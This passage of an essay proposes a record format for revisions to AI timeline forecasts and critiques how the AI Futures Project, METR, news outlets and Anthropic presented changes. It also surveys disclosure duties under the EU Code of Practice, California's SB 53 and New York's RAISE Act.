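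The staff kept records of the judgements. Bernanke wanted a system that could also calculate how much of a forecast error came from judgements, from assumptions about things like energy prices, and from the models. He warned that if forecasters constantly have to adjust a model's output, the model may be wrong.

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts made in mid-2021. In the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff attributed about half of that error to later rises in energy prices. They also found that the Bank had been forecasting too much unemployment since 2015, which nobody could have established from one or two forecasts. The Bank's growth forecasts looked more accurate against the first published data than against later revisions, so the assessment depended partly on which version of the data staff used.

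This work relies on an archive of about two million records. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the archive and a public software package for analysing it. The Bank has already changed how it models energy, but it is too early to tell whether any of this work has made its forecasts more accurate.

### The fields of an entry

An AI forecaster needs everything these rules ask for, plus a few things specific to AI, such as whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows down. Thirteen fields are enough:

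| Field | What to record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the forecaster changed her mind, and when she published | Shows what she could have known |
| Version | A number for the forecast and for the model | Lets readers compare the right pair |
| Target | The full definition of the event or quantity | Shows whether this is a revision or a new forecast |
| Condition | For example, no deliberate slowdown | Separates views on technology from views on politics |
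| Old and new distributions | The same percentiles from each, and both modes | Stops readers comparing a mode with a median |
| Type of cause | New observation, changed instrument, corrected model, changed input, intervention, or changed target or condition | Tells readers whether to doubt the forecaster's other results |
| Size of each cause | Months or percentage points | Shows which reasons mattered |
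| Evidence | Each source and its vintage | Makes a fair test possible later |
| Code and inputs | A saved copy of the old and new versions | Lets someone rerun the forecast |
| Judgement | The adjustment to the model's output, its total so far and the reason | Shows how far the forecaster is overriding her model |
| Who decided | A name | Gives readers someone to ask |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, their own number and why | Preserves a view that may prove right |
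| What would reverse the change | An observation and the forecast that would follow from it | Makes excuses harder |

The date field should include both the date the forecast changed and the date of publication, because the gap between them can be long. Lifland, for example, changed his AGI median in November 2025 because of a model that the group published in December. Someone who knew only the publication date would look for the cause in the wrong month.

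The judgement field needs a running total for the reason Bernanke identified. A forecaster who adds four months to her model's date in each of three updates ends up with a date a year later than the model's, but each entry would show only four months.

A forecaster who adjusts her model's result needs to record why, so that she knows when to remove the adjustment. In January 2026 Lifland set his date for top-expert-level AI earlier than his model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. If the model later includes hardware research, he should shrink the adjustment to avoid counting the same effect twice.

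The Bank of England's minutes are a good precedent for recording dissent, although they cover interest-rate decisions rather than the forecast. At the time of Bernanke's review, they listed the members who voted against a decision and the action each would have preferred, and summarised the arguments on both sides without attributing them to individuals. A company that rates the risk of its own models could keep the same kind of record, since employees may be more willing to object if their names aren't attached to their arguments.

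A forecaster can revise a date for several reasons, and the record needs to state what would undo each one. For example, if a forecaster moves a date earlier because of a fast trend and an impressive new system, a slowdown in the trend would undo the first reason but might not affect the second.

### An entry for April 2026

The table below fills in the fields for Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026, mostly from the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

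| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 |
| Version | AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025. The announcement gives no version number |
| Target | Automated Coder: an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Condition | Blank. The group did not make its assumption about slowdowns clear until August |
| Old and new distributions | Median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The text gives no other percentiles |
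| Type of cause | Changed instrument; new observations; shorter doubling time; lower time horizon required for the milestone. Minor causes: the passage of time, and small changes to the parameters for progress after automation |
| Size of each cause | Blank. Only the total, about a year and a half |
| Evidence | METR's Time Horizon 1.1, with results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. No vintage |
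| Code and inputs | Anyone can enter parameters on the model's website. Old and new values for the two main parameters only |
| Judgement | Blank. No figure for any adjustment to the model's output |
| Who decided | Kokotajlo, for his own forecast |
| Dissent | Lifland's median was mid-2030. The announcement gives his slower doubling time but doesn't otherwise explain the gap |
| What would reverse the change | Blank |

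Four fields are complete, five are partly filled and four are blank. This is good by the standards of AI forecasting, where many people publish a new date without explanation.

The group could have recorded the size of each main cause with little extra work. With two main parameters, fully dividing the change in the forecast between them takes four runs of the model, and the group already needed two of those for the old and new forecasts. Outsiders can only estimate the sizes roughly because they have to guess the other settings.

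The missing vintage matters because METR corrected its curve-fitting on 3 March, weeks before the announcement. The correction shortened recent systems' 50% horizons and tended to lengthen the 80% horizons, which Kokotajlo uses for his requirement. Anyone trying to reproduce his doubling time needs to know whether he used figures from before or after the correction.

A reader commenting on the announcement asked why the two forecasters differed and how large each disagreement was. A completed dissent field would have contained the answers. The main reason is probably that Lifland had required a far longer time horizon for an Automated Coder than Kokotajlo did.

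The announcement's subtitle refers to the group's promise to update "in both directions", but the text doesn't say what would move the date later. Kokotajlo could have written, for instance, that he would return to a doubling time of 5.5 months if the next three leading models all fell well below the four-month trend. His other main reason for the revision was how impressive he found Opus 4.6, and evidence that would reverse that judgment is harder to name. A system with a one-year horizon whose developer still depended on human engineers would do so, but it would arrive too late to be much use as a warning.

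### METR's list of updates

METR publishes a dated list of changes to its time horizons, and more forecasters should do the same. As of 2 September 2026, the list had 17 entries going back to March 2025. Fifteen announce results for new models, one records the launch of the page, and one reports a mistake. Readers can therefore see when each result appeared. METR also publishes its raw data and analysis code.

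The list gives much less information about the causes and sizes of revisions. The entry for 3 March reads, in full, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." This gives the type of cause but not which models' horizons changed, by how much or in which direction. A forecaster who relied on the list would know she had to download the data again, but not whether the correction was large enough to change the dates in her own forecasts.

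METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) supplied most of the missing fields 17 days later. It gives the faulty formula, the size of the effect and a chart of every model's horizon before and after the correction. It also explains that METR left the penalty in its code for convenience but made it too weak to have any practical effect. Without that explanation, someone checking the code could easily conclude that METR had never fixed the mistake.

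The note doesn't say who found the mistake or how, so readers can't judge whether METR's routine checks would catch another one. It does report a search for other weaknesses, which is a sensible response to a model error.

The list's largest omission is the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, which moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR didn't create the page until 6 February, but it added entries for events as far back as the previous March, so it could have included this one. Elsewhere on the page, METR labels both series and points to the announcement of the new version, so a careful reader will find the change. Someone who checks only the list would miss it.

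METR could fix most of this by adding a sentence to each entry. For March, it might read: "Recent models' estimated 50% horizons fall by up to 20% and estimated 80% horizons generally rise; model performance has not changed."

### Keeping the cost down

Most AI forecasting groups are small. At the Bank of England, 120 people from the teams that feed directly into the forecast answered Bernanke's staff survey, while the AI Futures Project updates its forecasts alongside its main work on a new scenario. Even at the Bank, some staff feared that extra scenarios would take too much time from the main forecast.

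Most fields in a revision record take little time to fill in. A forecaster who has just changed her mind already knows the date, the target, the old and new numbers and her reasons, and can probably write them down in 15 minutes. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model, so a short entry adds little to the total time. Working out how much each cause contributed to the revision and saving a working copy of the forecasting model take longer, so a small team could do these only for large revisions. It should at least save the inputs every time, because they may be impossible to recover later.

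Forecasters who follow AI closely may change their minds slightly every week, and a full entry for each change would make the important ones hard to find. Established rules require less for frequent or minor updates. Under Directive 203, analysts who write daily reports have to note changes but don't have to confirm that everything else is unchanged. PHE, England's former public health agency, reserved the right not to publish minor revisions when the work would outweigh the benefit.

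A forecaster could write a full entry only when a forecast changes by some threshold, such as five percentage points in the chance that a capability arrives by a given year, and log smaller changes in a single line. The threshold should apply to the total change since the last full entry. If it applied to each change separately, she could raise her forecast by two points five times without explaining the ten-point increase. If it applies to the total, the third change brings her to six points and requires a full entry.

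Corrected mistakes and changes to a forecast's target or conditions should get a full entry, however little the forecast moves. If a forecaster corrects a mistake that had made her date a year too early, and new data then bring it forward by a year, the published date doesn't change. Readers still need to know about the mistake, because it may have affected her other forecasts. They also need to know when a target or condition has changed, or they will later compare forecasts of different things.

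A threshold can also encourage the incrementalism that Bernanke criticised. If only large revisions require paperwork, forecasters have an incentive to keep their revisions small. The cumulative rule removes some of that incentive. Starting each time from the last entry will also tend to anchor forecasters to it, which they can reduce by occasionally forecasting from scratch before looking at the old forecast.

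I expect forecasters who rely on intuition to object that they often don't know why they changed their minds, so requiring a reason would lead them to invent one.

Forecasters can allow "unknown" as an answer when they can't say why they revised a forecast. Lifland's admission that he had forgotten his reasons is more useful than a plausible story written two years later, because readers then know not to treat those 15 years of movement as a response to particular evidence. A forecaster could be just as frank on the day of the revision, writing "I spent the week with people who expect AGI sooner, and can't name an argument that persuaded me." That would be an acceptable entry, and it would give the forecaster a good reason to look at the revision again a month later.

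## Publishing revisions, and what the law requires

A forecaster who keeps a full record of her revisions still has to decide how to announce them. If she publishes only a new date, readers will compare it with whatever old date they remember, which may be a different kind of date. That happened to the AI Futures Project in January 2026.

### The January 2026 articles

The group released its new forecasting model in December. The Guardian then ran a story about Kokotajlo under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he had moved his forecast for the automation of coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and for superintelligence to 2034. Someone who read only the headlines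 would think he had expected humanity to end in 2027 and now expected it several years later.

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of mistakes in the coverage. Four newspapers had compared two different statistics. The old date, 2027, was the group's most likely year (the mode), while the new one was the model's output with every parameter set to its median value. The same four newspapers treated the new date as Kokotajlo's view, although the parameter values were Lifland's. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians from one of Kokotajlo's tweets. Three of the articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, which the group denied.

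The table shows the newspapers' comparison alongside two like-for-like comparisons. Where the record gives only a year, the shift is measured from the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, automated coding | 2027 (mode) | Early 2030s (model at Lifland's median settings) | 3 to 6 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
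| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The newspapers were right that the date had moved later. Their gap also happened to be close to the three to five years by which the model's date for automated coding had moved, but Kokotajlo, who was featured in the headlines, had changed his own forecast by less.

Some coverage also got the cause wrong. The title of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) suggests that AI had slowed down. That is partly fair, since Kokotajlo had said in November that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. But the model's date moved mainly because the group corrected the model. If the new model is right, the old date was always too early, so the correction didn't give anyone more time.

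The group was partly to blame for the confusion. It had put a year in the scenario's title, and one contributor's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, summarised the plot as what "we think" would happen, with an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. A careful journalist could have taken that for a firm prediction. The group admitted only that some of its figures had not been prominent enough. It did not accept that it had overstated its confidence, and pointed out that *AI 2027* had stressed its uncertainty several times.

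It still made changes on both points, adding a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, switching the model's website to Kokotajlo's settings, and publishing a table of the mode, the median and the median-settings date for each milestone. Four newspapers had missed or ignored the note naming Lifland as the source of the old settings, which suggests that a label is not enough. Readers will treat whichever number appears first as the forecast, so it should be the one the group wants quoted.

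### Presenting the old and new forecasts

Most of these mistakes would have been harder to make if the group had published the old and new numbers together from the start. It could have begun its announcement by saying that it had corrected its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is automated, which moved the model's date for automated coding three to five years later. A second sentence could have given each forecaster's old and new medians.

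That opening puts the cause before the date, because readers who see a date move without an explanation will usually assume that the world has changed, not the model. If there were several causes, the forecaster should lead with the largest and state how much it moved the date.

A forecaster should also report the same statistic as last time, for the same milestone and the same person's forecast. If she now prefers medians to modes, she should give both statistics for the old and new forecasts. If she never calculated the old median, she can often get it by rerunning the old model. If she can't, she should say that no like-for-like comparison exists, because otherwise a journalist will compare the mismatched figures.

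Old versions should stay online, each with a notice linking to the latest one. Other people's articles link to them, and critics need them to check what a forecaster used to think. The notice matters as much as the archive. The AI Futures Project's January reply now opens with a line directing readers to its April update. Without that line, someone arriving from a search engine would take January's medians for current ones, although both forecasters have since moved to earlier dates.

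### When to announce a revision

A forecaster can publish on a fixed schedule or whenever she changes her mind. A schedule stops her from choosing a convenient moment, such as a day when other news will draw attention away from an embarrassing change. Readers can also learn from a scheduled report that her forecast hasn't changed, whereas they can't tell what silence means if she has no schedule.

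Publishing forecasts on a fixed schedule delays revisions. If forecasts come out every six months and important news arrives at random, it takes three months on average for the news to be reflected in a forecast. That delay hardly matters for a milestone 20 years away, but it matters a great deal for one that may be a year away. Publishing at once, however, gives the forecaster less time to find mistakes. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published new dates before it had worked out why METR's findings differed so much from its model's predictions.

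One compromise is to keep a schedule but also publish between the scheduled dates when a forecast moves by more than a stated amount. The first announcement can be short, with the new number, the main reason for the change and a date for the full breakdown. The forecaster should choose the threshold beforehand. Otherwise she may rush out the changes that make her look perceptive and leave the others for the next scheduled report.

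### Corrections and silent edits

Publishers can correct a spelling mistake on a web page without telling readers. But if an edit might lead someone who relied on the old version to calculate or decide something differently, the page needs a dated note giving the old wording or number and the reason for the change. Lifland put his updated timelines model of 2025 online without an announcement, even though its medians were about two years later than those of the published versions.

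Wording can matter as much as numbers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The February 2026 version described this as compressing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified the first meaning and called the edit minor.

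Doubling the pace of AI progress would probably produce much larger gains than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an example in which developers normally gain a factor of 3 a year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, for a combined factor of 9. At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, a factor of 81.

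If the threshold had been about productivity, critics could have used Anthropic's own staff surveys to argue that the company had crossed it, months before METR's November findings on overall progress. The company probably did mean overall progress from the start. It could show this in April because it explained the ambiguity and published a redline, a copy with the changes marked. If it had changed the sentence without saying so, anyone who noticed later would have suspected it of changing the threshold to avoid crossing it.

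### Evidence that can't be published

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. The details of a biological test could help an attacker, and an account of what speeds up a company's research could help its competitors, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued when he defended the redactions in METR's November report. If forecasters could use only public evidence, AI companies would have to leave out most of what they know, and their forecasts would be worse.

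On the other hand, outsiders can't check a forecast that rests on hidden evidence, and the company choosing what to hide usually has an interest in the conclusion. Suppose 30% of a company's findings are alarming, and it withholds 60% of those but only 20% of the reassuring ones. The chance that a withheld finding is alarming is then

0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

If the company withheld both kinds equally often, the chance would be 30%. Readers who don't know which policy it follows have good reason to worry more when they see a redaction. An honest company suffers from this suspicion too, so it gains from letting an independent reviewer read everything and report whether the redactions change the overall impression.

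Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions and aims to have outside experts review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to approve the reviewers. The company still proposes the names, but this arrangement is better than letting the managers under review decide alone.

A forecaster can also publish two forecasts, one based on public evidence and one based on everything she knows. If the first is 2030 and the second is 2028, readers know that the two-year difference rests on evidence they can't check. Competitors would learn that the hidden evidence points to faster progress, but not why. The company should keep the unredacted version and set a date for releasing it where it can. Competitive reasons for secrecy often expire within a year or two, but setting a date may not be possible for information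 that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as helping people make biological weapons. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in another way.

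Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers who sign the Code write a framework, which sets out how they manage systemic risks, and a Model Report for each model. Both are relevant to revisions. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers.

| Measure | What signatories agree to do |
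|---|---|
| 1.1 | Estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached, and justify the estimate |
| 1.3 | Log how and why each framework update was made, with a version number and date; reassess the framework at least every 12 months |
| 1.4 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of approving it |
| 7.3 | Describe how future models may differ in capabilities and behaviour |
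| 7.6 | Update a Model Report when its case for acceptable risk weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models; log how and why |
| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the updated report within five business days |
| 10.1 | Keep records of model tests and safeguards for at least 10 years after release |
| 10.2 | Publish summaries if the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks |

Of these rules, Measure 1.1 comes closest to regulating forecasts. Signatories may give their estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or estimates made jointly with other companies. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Because the estimate is part of the framework, and every framework update needs a log entry, a signatory that changes its date should have to explain why.

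The duty has gaps. Each company defines its own risk tiers, so it can move a forecast date by redefining a tier. It also doesn't have to report the same statistic each time. A company could estimate "2027 to 2029" one year and give a distribution with a median of 2029 the next, and nobody could tell whether it had become more or less worried. The public may never see the estimate, because companies are allowed to remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish.

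Measure 7.6 is stronger because it covers several reasons for revising a risk assessment. A signatory must update its report if the model gains new abilities, if people start to use it in materially different ways, or if a serious incident or near miss occurs. It must also update the report if better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong, even if the model has not changed. The same applies if a condition that the signatory listed in the report beforehand is met, much as a forecaster might record in advance what would change her mind.

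Model Reports must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers elicit the model's full capabilities. This lets a regulator separate changes in capability from changes in safeguards.

Regular reports take up safety staff's time even when little has changed. The Code waives the six-month update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools are unchanged, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. METR (2025) has reduced the work further with a free template that includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. A later edition, also from METR (2025), comes as a marked-up comparison and has a heading for a changelog.

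Signatories can leave the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, though they would still have to comply with the AI Act. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new text.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, which Mayer Brown (2025) defines as those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

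California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, it normally sends the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

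Under the statute, the 30-day deadline for explaining a change to the framework starts when the developer makes the change. A company that discovers in March that its risk estimates were far too low, and rewrites its framework in September, has until October to explain the rewrite. In August 2026 the National Law Review listed the framework and release duties as in effect, and said developers must update the framework within 30 days of a material change. A reader could take "material change" to mean a change in the danger.

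The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule as California's law, in section 1421. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, a phrase missing from the California text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in December 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, which could in principle define what counts as a justification.

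Both laws let companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A company that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These requirements address some of the suspicion that redactions cause, though neither provision requires an independent reader to check the original.

Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. That exception protects honest, reasonable forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The laws prohibit making a misleading statement, and it is less clear whether that covers leaving a published estimate online after the company stops believing it.

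New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so fear of bad publicity will probably do more than the fine to make companies explain themselves.

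### Forecasts that the rules miss

Apart from the EU's timeline estimates, these duties concern safety policies and the risks of particular models. They don't apply to the AI Futures Project, METR or expert panels, which don't train frontier models. They also don't cover most of AI companies' predictions. When Dario Amodei changes his date for powerful AI in an essay, California's 30-day rule doesn't apply, because the essay isn't part of Anthropic's framework. The ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, and a prediction about what AI will be able to do is not obviously a statement about risk.

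A company can change a risk rating without triggering the 30-day rule. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" in August 2026, California's law would have required a justification only if the framework had changed too. Otherwise, the company would only have had to publish a summary of its latest assessment with its next model. Under the EU's Code, a company that raised such a rating because of new incidents would normally have to update its Model Report and explain the change to the AI Office within days of approving the update. The public would see only whatever summary the company released.

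None of the rules requires a company to show an old estimate next to the new one, say how much each cause contributed to the change, or check past estimates against what happened. The state laws don't set a standard for the justification, so a company could try to satisfy them with a single sentence.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what a company may publish when it makes a large change. Until February 2026, the policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises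 to meet its recommendations for the industry on its own.

The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. MarketNews' *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy*, a repost of the announcement with a summary in Russian, adds three more reasons: the capability thresholds had proved blurrier than Anthropic expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the most demanding safeguards alone.

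These reasons are of different kinds. The blurred thresholds are a measurement problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. On regulation, Anthropic had misjudged how quickly governments would act. On safeguards, it corrected an earlier belief about what one company could achieve. Anthropic didn't say how much each reason mattered, so readers can't tell whether it would restore the old commitment if, for example, Congress passed a strong law.

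Anthropic's main reason for dropping its best-known safety commitment was a forecast about its rivals. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but that "it looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it." It gave no probability or date. A company that drops such a commitment because of a prediction ought to publish the prediction in a form that could be proved wrong. Anthropic could have named the actions it expected from its rivals, and said what it would do if they hadn't happened by the end of 2027.

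In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment. A forecaster with that impression would have expected Anthropic to pause at certain thresholds, and after February she should have thought such a pause less likely. Neither version of the policy would have helped her predict November's pretraining delay, which Amodei says was unrelated to any safety incident.

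Anthropic did better on presentation. It published its reasoning on the day the new version took effect, well within California's 30-day limit, and has kept every version since 2023 online. Its page of updates gives a dated reason for each change, and some entries are candid. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. In the same entry, it admitted that it couldn't use its methods to predict confidently how far developers could scale up a model before it became dangerous, although its earlier policy had called for a safety margin of that kind.

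The weakest point is how Anthropic compares old and new versions. Its page lists redlines for the small changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which changed almost everything. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so a table of each old commitment, its replacement and the reason for the change would have been more useful. Williams and Freund had to work out what had changed from the two documents. Small changes can also be hard to follow. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but did not say on the page whether the new threshold was easier or harder to reach.

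The rewrite partly specifies what would reverse it. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Outsiders can watch for that condition, although Anthropic decides when it is confident enough.

California's rule may not have covered the rewrite. It requires companies to justify material changes to the framework that the law mandates, whatever they call it. Anthropic's policy may serve some legal requirements, but the company addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. If the mandated framework is a separate document, a company could rewrite its best-known safety policy without having to explain the change publicly, as long as it left that document unchanged. To its credit, Anthropic explained its rewrite anyway, but a less forthcoming company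 might not.
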